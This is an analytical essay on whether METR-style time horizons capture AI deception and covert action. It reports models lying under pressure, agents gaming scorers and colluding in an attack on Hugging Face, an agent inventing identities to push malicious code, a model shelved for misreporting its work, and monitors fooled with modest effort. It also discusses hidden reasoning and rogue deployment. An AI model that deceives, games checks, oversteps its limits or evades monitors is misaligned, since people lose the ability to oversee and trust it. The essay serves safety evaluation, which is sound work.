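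A time horizon doesn't measure a model's ability to deceive or act covertly, or its propensity to do so. METR's tasks involve nobody to mislead, and a model has no reason to deceive anyone unless it is stuck and has an incentive to cheat. The scoring program ignores what a model says about its work, so a model that admits it failed gets the same score as one that falsely claims success. Deception can still lengthen a time horizon if it hides cheating from METR's reviewers.

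### Why task length says little about a covert act

A bookkeeper can leave one payment out of a monthly report in seconds. Whether anyone notices depends on who reads the report, what other records they compare it with, and whether the person who received the payment is likely to mention it. Someone who has worked in the office for ten years may know all this, but a temporary worker would have to guess.

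METR's formula does not account for this kind of difficulty. For the system in the earlier example, with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, it predicts a 99% success rate on any task that takes a person 30 seconds. That rate is reasonable for finding a file but implausible for getting away with an omission that several people might discover.

METR's method of measuring human time makes the problem worse because it averages only the successful attempts. If ten people try to hide the payment, nine get caught and the tenth takes 20 seconds, the human time is 20 seconds. Leaving out failed attempts makes the human times somewhat too short in programming, but for a covert act it discards nearly all the information about how hard the act is.

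Counting preparation time doesn't solve this, because it depends on who attempts the task and what they already know. The temporary worker might need three months to learn how the office works, the long-serving employee needs no time, and an AI agent might find the same knowledge in a folder of documents. The human time could therefore be 20 seconds or three months.

Length matters more when a deception has to last. If each check has a 5% chance of exposing it, the deception survives 20 checks about 36% of the time. The chance of survival depends on how many checks there are and how good they are, and 20 checks could take place in a day or over two years. A time horizon is more informative about covert plans that also require a lot of ordinary engineering, because it measures that part of the work.

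### Lying under pressure

Many tests of honesty mostly measure knowledge, as the study of safetywashing found for TruthfulQA. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from knowledge by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. The paper defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intention that someone accept it as true. By this definition, a model that believes the US poverty rate in 2020 was 9% and says so is inaccurate but honest, while one that knows the rate was 11.4% and writes that it was below 5% is lying.

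Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples has a human-written prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, such as having to write a press statement in a role where the truth is inconvenient. The researchers then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers contradict one another, they record that the model has no belief, and don't count anything it said under pressure as a lie. Another language model identifies what each reply claims, and a program compares the claims. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

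Lying was common among the leading models of early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. None of the leading models was explicitly honest in more than 46%. When they neither lied nor were explicitly honest, they avoided the question or had no consistent belief. To check that these were lies rather than confusion, GPT-4o was taken out of its role and asked whether its previous answer had been truthful. Its answer matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases.

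Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but also to lie more. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two measures, was 0.87 between computing power and accuracy and −0.60 between computing power and honesty.

Part of that negative correlation may come from the scoring, because a model can only lie about things it has beliefs about. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief on 40% of the questions and a large one on 90%, and each lies on half of the questions where it has one. The small model then lies on 20% of all questions and the large one on 45%, although they are equally willing to lie. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often. The result is therefore good evidence that scale doesn't make models honest, but weaker evidence that it makes them dishonest.

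A model's tendency to lie can also change while its knowledge stays the same. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B, a small open-source model, by 12.2 percentage points, although the instruction contained no information about poverty rates or any other subject of the questions. No engineering score would have shown whether a developer had included it.

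MASK covers only a narrow kind of deception. It counts false statements but not misleading omissions, and the model has to keep up the lie for only one reply. Some of the prompts come close to asking for a falsehood, so the lying rate partly measures obedience. The rate can't show whether a model would mislead someone for its own purposes.

### Stealth and situational awareness

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published two sets of tests that measure the ability to deceive more directly. One measures stealth, a model's ability to get around basic oversight. The other measures situational awareness, its ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it is running in. They argued that a model would need both abilities to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions.

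In the stealth tests, the model receives a devious objective and must achieve it without raising suspicion. One test gives it a customer support job with rules that slow it down and occasional checks on whether it follows them. It gets the best score by breaking rules only where it is unlikely to be penalized. Because the researchers tell the model to behave this way, the test measures its ability to do so, not whether it would choose to.

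A typical test of situational awareness gives the model a task that needs a long answer, but a setting limits how much it can write at a time. To succeed, the model has to notice the limit and change the setting. A person could make the change in seconds. The hard part is realising that the obstacle is part of the model's own configuration, which the task doesn't mention.

Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth tests and three of 11 situational awareness tests. Google described these results as broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, with gains on two of the awareness tests and a much lower score on one of the stealth tests. In the same report, however, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro was better than the 2.5 models at machine learning research, especially on two tasks from RE-Bench, the collection that supplies some of the longest tasks in METR's suite.

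This is the most direct comparison of the two abilities so far, but it is small. It covers only one step between model generations, and one different test result would change the stealth score by 25 percentage points. A model could also have deliberately underperformed. Google looked for such sandbagging and found none, although Gemini 3 Pro sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in an artificial environment.

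According to the blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro in its combined category of machine learning research and misalignment. Google called the newer model too inconsistent to reach the threshold. It gave no details, so the gains could have been in research alone.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) treats ability and propensity separately. It defines a level of stealth and situational awareness above which a misaligned model may begin to pose a risk. If a model reaches this level, Google may then consider whether it has the propensities that would make it dangerous.

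### Covert actions before and after training

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal that the developer or user did not set), published a study with OpenAI on changing models' tendency to scheme. The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI then trained two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, to read written principles against such behaviour and reason about them before acting.

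Across 26 tests that differed from the training material, the rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold after training, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. If the training did not change the models' engineering skills, METR would have measured about the same time horizon before and after it.

The rates probably overstate the improvement. After the training, the models wrote more often that they might be in a test, and they took fewer covert actions when they wrote this. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the models suspecting a test. A few serious failures also remained, and a rate of 0.4% matters for a model that carries out millions of tasks. But even if the true improvement was much smaller, the study shows that developers can change how often a model acts covertly with a few weeks or months of further training, without building a new and more capable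 model.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Reading a model's chain of thought can expose deception only if the model has to write its reasoning down. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, used METR's method to estimate how much models can work out without writing down their reasoning.

He gave models fairly easy mathematics problems and made them answer immediately. He had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical participant in the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, and used those estimates as the human times. He then fitted METR's curve and found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every nine months. METR's estimate for the same model on software tasks, where it could reason in writing and use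 tools, was more than 80 times as long, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

A model's time horizon without written reasoning affects how far anyone can trust its chain of thought. Google rated 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning as comprehensible, and believes it reflects the model's real reasoning on tasks where reasoning is necessary. The horizon is an attempt to measure how long a task can be before written reasoning becomes necessary. If a model can solve a three-minute problem without writing out its reasoning, its chain of thought might never mention a plan of similar difficulty. At the measured rate of doubling, the horizon would reach about 15 minutes by mid-2027.

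This is the closest anyone has come to applying a time horizon to deception, but Greenblatt measured an ability that would make deception harder to detect, not how well models deceive or how often they try. Nobody timed people on the problems, and the human times depend on a language model's judgement. Skill at mental mathematics may also be a poor guide to skill at planning a deception, where the hard part is often guessing what someone else will notice. And a model with a 3.5-minute horizon can't necessarily carry out a covert act that takes a person 20 seconds, for the same reasons as in the bookkeeper's case.

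### The Hugging Face attack

Three events in 2026 involved deception or unsanctioned action by much stronger models. They illustrate how these behaviours relate to engineering ability, but they can't be used to test the relation because nobody varied one condition while holding the others fixed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks that to investigate thoroughly, investigators would need to be able to rerun the models in similar situations, search their training data, and ideally retrain them with parts of the data removed.

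In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they had to break into test software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents involved had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

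Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". One of the most severe cases the team found was a proposed code change with a misleading description. Most of the deception targeted a program. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and an unreleased OpenAI model for most of the rest.

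A long horizon would have been a reason to expect agents like these could do skilled technical work for many hours. METR estimated Sol's horizon at about 11 hours under its usual rule. But a horizon measures one agent working alone, and METR found that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached individually, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. So the horizon would have underestimated what the group could do.

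It would not have shown what the agents would choose to do. The online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* describes one agent that had the same opportunity as the others but considered the attack malicious and stayed out of it. METR had published a better warning in June, when it reported that Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested in the same way. Even so, the attack surprised one of METR's investigators, who called it "an absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

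### AISI's 122 runs

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned behaviour in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

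| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or told it not to.

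Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%, but these rates are not reliable estimates of how often either model does so. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and some later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

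A time horizon could have led readers to expect that the strongest models would keep working on a hard problem for a long time and find technical routes nobody had planned for. But it gave no reason to expect that one of those routes would be a campaign of false identities, because METR's suite has no maintainer to persuade. The agent's strong engineering also doesn't seem to have made it especially convincing, since it failed to deceive the person whose approval it most needed. However, one failure is weak evidence that it can't deceive people, and AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

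### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a report by The Wall Street Journal, says the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set and less reliable at explaining what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

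A time horizon could have been misleading here. A model that completes more long tasks gets a longer horizon, so the chart would probably have shown improvement just as the model became less honest and less obedient. OpenAI gave no rates, so the size of either change is unknown.

Persistence may have produced both changes. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. This persistence lengthens a model's time horizon, but it also leads the model to look for a workaround when it should stop and ask for permission. Jain told the Journal that the right balance is hard to find. OpenAI called the main model in the Hugging Face attack a "highly-persistent internal model", and AISI also listed persistence among the causes of its incident. These three cases give some reason to suspect that training for longer tasks can increase unsanctioned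 behaviour unless developers also train against it, though they are too few to establish a pattern.

OpenAI seems to see the deception as a problem of propensity. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. The later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. If it uses the same base model, that result would fit this view.

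### Role-play, faulty tests and over-interpretation

Some of this behaviour may not be deception in the ordinary sense, because a model that has read thousands of stories about rogue AI could be playing a part the prompt suggests. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* tested Gemini 3.0 and 3.1 models on coding work that gave them an opportunity for sabotage. Some runs added a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models, or a prompt that encouraged the model to pursue goals. Sabotage in these runs shows that the model will act on a goal someone gives it, but it is much weaker evidence that the model already has such a goal.

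Models committed less sabotage when the prompt no longer contained phrases like "a powerful agentic AI", and one commenter on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* asked how much of the result came from those phrases. Models sometimes concluded that they were being tested on their ability to deceive and ought to pass. Gemini 3.1 wrote more about scheming than earlier versions did. The commenter asked whether this reflected greater ability, worse alignment or better role-play, but the amount of such writing doesn't show which.

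Faulty tests are another explanation. Impossible tasks played a part in both the Hugging Face attack and some of AISI's runs, and a model that can't succeed honestly has an unusual incentive to try something else. The evidence so far was mixed, and AISI could not yet say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

These objections are strong reasons not to treat a rate from a test as the rate in ordinary use. If certain phrases or impossible tasks trigger the behaviour, it may be rare elsewhere. But the objections are weaker grounds for reassurance. The maintainer in AISI's incident was a real person who received the messages, and malicious code would have done the same damage even if the agent had thought it was playing a game. Ordinary users also give agents impossible tasks by accident.

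### Whether general ability still raises the ability to deceive

Even if the points above about propensity are right, models that are better at engineering may also be better at deception. To mislead someone for long, a model has to remember what it has said, work out what the other person knows, and notice which claims they could check. This takes memory and reasoning, which also help with long software tasks. Larger models in MASK had more consistent beliefs, which a model needs to tell a deliberate lie. Hiding something in a large software project also requires understanding the project.

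This argument is plausible, and over several generations of models the two abilities probably rise together, so a much longer time horizon is some reason to test for deception again. But a longer horizon is a poor substitute for the test. Gemini 3 Pro improved at research engineering without improving at stealth, and its successor's results are too vague to show whether that was an exception. AISI's incident fits the argument only if the five models that did nothing wrong were weaker than Mythos 5 and Sol, and differences in how the companies train their models could also explain the incident.

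Settling the matter would take stealth scores for dozens of models, adjusted for release date as Zhu did for ordinary benchmarks. The tests would also have to instruct the models to deceive, since a model that tends to be honest could otherwise score low even if it can lie well.

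## Using time horizons in safety arguments and capability thresholds

A developer or an outside evaluator can argue that a model is safe because it is unable to do what a particular harm would require. An inability argument based on a time horizon has three steps:

1. The harm requires an engineering task that would take a skilled person L hours.
2. The model rarely succeeds at tasks of that length.
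3. The model is therefore unlikely to cause the harm.

Safety arguments based on a short time horizon are appealing because they don't require knowing the model's goals. A model that can't do the work needed to cause a harm won't cause it, whatever its goals are.

### A 40-hour task

Suppose the harm requires 40 hours of work and the model has a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. Forty hours is 4.32 doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are −2.59 and the success rate is about 7%. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, the task is 1.32 doublings longer, and the success rate is about 31%.

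A determined user can try more than once. If each attempt has a 7% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 52%.

| 50% horizon | One attempt | Ten independent attempts | One attempt, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7% | 51% | About 1 in a million |
| 16 hours | 31% | 98% | 18% |

These figures extrapolate METR's curve beyond the longest tasks in its suite, which take people about 30 hours. The last column uses Ord's formula, which gives the weaker model a much lower chance of success. A flatter curve would raise the estimated success rate on tasks this long. With a slope of 0.4, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.5, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed 15% of the time.

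The ten attempts are also unlikely to be independent. Repeated runs of one task usually have the same result, so a model that lacks a necessary skill may fail all ten times. Attacks on ten different companies would be closer to independent, because each company has its own weaknesses. Failed attempts can also attract attention. If each failure had a 50% chance of getting the model shut down, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would fall from 51% to 13%.

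L is often the least certain part, because nobody can measure how long people take to cause a catastrophe. If the harm needed only ten hours of work, a single attempt by the weaker model would have a 20% chance of succeeding.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR used this kind of reasoning in August 2025 to assess three threats from OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The first was the automation of AI research, which METR defines as making researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise setting off a rapid intelligence explosion. The second was rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires the resources to run independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down. The third was sabotage inside an AI company.

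Some of these dangers could arise before a company releases a model, so METR also asked whether "incremental development" beyond GPT-5 might create them. METR defined incremental development as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, without risky changes to the model's design or what it can access. It concluded that such development was very unlikely to lead to automated research or rogue replication.

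A short measured horizon is reassuring only if the model did not deliberately underperform. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two ways of checking this. An AI reviewer read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model had probably not done so. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether anything METR couldn't see might make the results misleading.

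METR published a summary of such answers in November 2025, when it evaluated the next model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that it had not suppressed relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any known technique that would drastically improve performance. It also said it did not rely on the model for critical safety work. METR had not verified these statements and assumed they were true. The inability argument therefore depended partly on statements from a developer with an interest in the outcome.

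### From a horizon to a forecast

In its November evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used the model's time horizon to reach a conclusion about risk. The horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. METR extended the trend by six months and took the top of the range of plausible outcomes. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought most reasonable variations of the method would give estimates below 20 hours.

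METR considered even a 20-hour time horizon too short for the dangers it had in mind. Twenty hours is the upper limit of the forecast, not the point where danger begins. An agent with that horizon would still fail more than half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a video game by playing it, or setting up a system to run language models that keeps working when hardware fails.

On automated research, METR argued that the time spent checking AI-written code limits the speedup. If reviewing and correcting the code takes more than 10% of the time researchers would need to write it themselves, they can't become ten times as fast, even if the AI writes instantly. A tenfold speedup would need agents reliable enough to work with very little review. Rogue replication would require an agent to evade law enforcement and fraud investigators for a long time, which METR expected to demand much greater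 reliability on more complex work.

METR also treated the benchmark as an upper bound on what agents could do in practice. Earlier agents had solved hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. This gap between the benchmark and real work makes the economic effects of AI harder to predict, but it strengthens an inability argument because it suggests that agents are less able than their time horizons imply.

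METR had little direct evidence about long tasks. It tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, including an early version, on two programming projects that would take people more than 20 hours, and the model failed all five attempts at each. On a success curve with the model's time horizon and a slope of 0.6, it should succeed about 15% of the time at 20 hours, so ten independent attempts would all fail about a fifth of the time. The failures are therefore consistent with that curve, but also with a much more pessimistic one.

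The forecast covered only OpenAI and assumed no sudden breakthrough. Within six months, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had come close to the forecast's worst case and Claude Mythos Preview had passed it. METR measured both models on a newer task suite, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that a safety argument based on a six-month forecast must be renewed often.

### What remains in 2026

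A longer time horizon weakens the argument that a model is unlikely to complete a harmful task, unless the task is correspondingly longer. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, the predicted chance of success falls to 7% only when a task takes 320 hours, or almost two months of full-time work, and falls below 1% only when it takes more than 3,200 hours. No time-horizon suite has enough tasks of these lengths to check either prediction.

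Cheating has also become a larger source of uncertainty. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success raised the estimated horizon by about an hour. When METR also removed seven faulty tasks, the estimate was 5 hours 15 minutes, which it still considered far from worrying. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same check gave more than 270 hours, so the check was no longer reassuring.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research or reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This is still an inability argument, but it relies mainly on evidence other than the time horizon.

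METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its first Frontier Risk Report. In February and March, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for that report. Agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries.

METR defined a "rogue deployment" as a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

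That conclusion is reassuring because models are bad at stealth and the safeguards work, but a time horizon measures neither. To test the safeguards, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned this in private notes, and monitors that could read them would have caught the plan almost immediately. A model that has to write out its reasoning would have the same disadvantage.

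METR has since moved further from judging one model at a time. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes assessing each developer on three subjects: how its models behave and whether training may be hiding worse behaviour, whether its agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. A time horizon is most relevant to the third.

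### Harms that do not need one long task

The inability argument can fail even for a model with a short horizon, because its first step assumes that the harm requires one agent to complete one long engineering task.

Persuasion is the clearest exception, because even a small model can be persuasive and there is no L to compare with the model's horizon. METR stated in November 2025 that it had not assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's persuasive abilities, so its finding of low risk did not cover them.

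Human helpers are another exception. Suppose a criminal divides a 40-hour project into 20 two-hour parts and gives them to a model with a two-hour horizon. If each part has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that the model gets all 20 right on the first attempt is about one in a million. But if the criminal can recognise a faulty part and ask again, allowing up to five attempts per part raises the chance of finishing the project to 53%. In practice, the model would probably fail some parts on every attempt. If it failed a third of them this way, the criminal would have to do about 13 hours of the work instead of 40.

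This plan requires a project that divides neatly and a person who can tell good work from bad. An amateur would find these requirements much harder to meet than an expert who lacks only time. An inability argument about a model working alone therefore doesn't apply to a skilled person using the model.

A group of agents can also achieve more than any one of them could alone, as in the Hugging Face attack, because an agent that can use another's partial success doesn't have to complete the whole task itself.

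Some harms consist of many short tasks. Writing one tailored fraudulent message might take a person ten minutes. A model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would succeed at a ten-minute software task about 90% of the time. If the same rate applied to fraudulent messages, 10,000 attempts would produce about 9,000 competent ones. A person would need ten months of full-time work to write all 10,000, but the model only has to complete ten-minute tasks.

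### The case for watching engineering first

The defence of METR's approach is that the most serious scenarios still require research, hacking or other engineering. An AI system that takes control from people would probably have to improve AI systems, break into computers, or acquire and maintain the machines it runs on. METR regards automated research and rogue replication as precursors to a takeover, and thinks the overall risk of a takeover is probably low if AI systems can do neither.

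Engineering ability is worth measuring early and often, because a chatbot that is extremely persuasive but can't maintain a server would have to rely on the people it had persuaded for everything else. Those people could do a great deal, as people in political movements and frauds do, but their involvement would also give others a chance to notice and intervene.

Time horizons may also indicate how capable a model is of one form of covert action. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November describes preliminary tests in which a model had to work on a software task while secretly carrying out a second one. Models with longer horizons were better at evading automated monitors. They were also better at monitoring other models, so the result doesn't show whether evaders or monitors gain the advantage as horizons grow. It is, however, some evidence that engineering ability and this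 kind of stealth rise together.

Sabotage is the main gap in the defence. An agent that works inside an AI company doesn't need to build up resources. It might only have to secretly change a safety test or leave a flaw in some code. METR acknowledged in November 2025 that sabotage could contribute to a takeover without either precursor, but it left most of the subject out of that evaluation, partly because a convincing assessment might require much closer cooperation with the developer. A low engineering score is therefore most reassuring about scenarios in which an AI system has to build something large from outside the company.

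### Persuasion in OpenAI's frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that specify which dangerous abilities they track and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks increasingly mention manipulation and deception, but they are much vaguer about how to measure those abilities than about how to measure abilities related to cyberattacks or weapons.

In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed persuasion as one of its main categories, along with cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and reduced the tracked categories to three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

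OpenAI removed persuasion because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It made sandbagging and long-range autonomy "research categories", for which it was still developing threat models and tests.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. Under the old framework, the highest level of persuasion risk described a model that could get almost anyone to act on certain beliefs. The blogger accepted that society would have to respond to persuasive AI in other ways, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. The objection is fair as far as that highest level is concerned, since a model with such power could plainly cause severe harm. The experiments on persuasion so far show effects that are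 much smaller and fade within months, which fits OpenAI's position better.

For the categories it does track, OpenAI uses tests closer to METR's. The GPT-5.2 system card, which documents the model's safety testing, lists four research or engineering tests under AI self-improvement: OpenAI PRs, MLE-Bench, PaperBench and OPQA. The list doesn't include a time horizon, though one could supplement these tests.

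### The EU code and manipulation

Manipulation appears again in a second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet legal requirements. It is OpenAI's public summary of how it follows the safety and security part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The document also serves as OpenAI's framework under a California law on advanced AI. It covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

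It has three tiers for cyber offence and none for harmful manipulation. The highest cyber tier includes a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring can find an influence campaign only after it has started, whereas randomised experiments can already measure how persuasive a new model is before release.

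The loss-of-control tiers combine engineering ability with deception. A model in the middle tier does complex, sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. It might finish a whole software project or hide a flaw that expert reviewers miss. A time horizon is evidence of how well a model does sustained work, but not of how well it evades detection. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory too, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

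In the same document, OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on ability, but an inability argument needs an upper bound. OpenAI says some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but it combines them with expert judgement and other evidence. When it couldn't rule this out, it sometimes treated the model as having reached the threshold. Under such a policy, a very uncertain time horizon is a reason for stronger safeguards even if the central estimate looks safe.

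### Google DeepMind's levels

Google moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI on persuasion in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the abilities for which it defines a Critical Capability Level (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model at such a level could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the new tests for harmful manipulation included human participants.

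To reach the manipulation level in the current version of Google's framework, from April 2026, a model must be able to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in specific high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. An average shift of 13 points in a political survey would be relevant but would not show that a model had reached this level. Google calls this level exploratory as well, and recommends less strict security for it than for automated AI research, partly because harm from manipulation would develop more slowly.

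Google DeepMind's testing method is more concrete than OpenAI's. Researchers randomly assign participants to use no AI, talk to a model told to steer them, or talk to a model not explicitly told to do so (Google DeepMind, 2026). The researchers record how often the model attempts manipulation and how well the attempts work, so they can detect a model that manipulates people without being explicitly told to.

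Google's framework assesses strategic behaviour through instrumental reasoning, or working out how to reach a goal, including by getting around people who might interfere. A model reaches the threshold for concern when this reasoning gives it enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Below that threshold, Google's policy relies on an inability argument, accepting the risk because the model should lack the necessary abilities. Above it, Google considers the safeguards and the model's propensities.

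Google also judges automated research using evidence from its own work, such as how much AI is speeding up its researchers. It can do this because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into automating research with AI than it does. This evidence avoids some of the problems of a benchmark, but outsiders can't easily check it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new version of the framework overall but criticised its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

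### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) tied specific levels of ability to specific safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, is organised around a roadmap for safety work and regular risk reports, with rules for external review of the reports. A report can include a time horizon, but its conclusion about risk has to rest on all the evidence together. This makes it easier to include evidence about deception that doesn't fit a threshold, but it also leaves readers with more judgement to check and fewer fixed tests.

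When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. Such a report can cover questions that a model's time horizon can't settle, including whether the model would try to undermine the company's work and whether anyone would notice.

### Matching claims to measurements

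A model can fail a test of something it is able to do, so each measurement below supports a claim of inability only if the testers have made a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance. When testing propensity, the equivalent risk is that the model behaves well because it recognises the test.

| Claim about a model | Measurement that could support it | What a time horizon adds |
|---|---|---|
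| It can or can't do long engineering work | Success rates on tasks at least as long as the work in question, with measured human times and a review for cheating | Direct evidence, up to the longest tasks in the suite |
| It has good or poor long-range judgement | Blind expert grading of open-ended projects by AI and people, and success rates on real projects with slow feedback | Weak evidence, because the tasks come with fixed goals |
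| It is or isn't very persuasive | Randomised experiments on people that measure beliefs and actions, with a control group, human persuaders and a later follow-up | Very little, because persuasion depends heavily on post-training and on the listener |
| It can or can't deceive people | Tests that instruct it to mislead people or act covertly while capable investigators look for signs of it | A reason to test again when the horizon grows, but no substitute for the test |
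| It tends or doesn't tend to deceive | Rates of deception without instructions to deceive, in varied and realistic settings, together with investigations of real incidents | Nothing direct, since further training can change the tendency while engineering ability stays the same |
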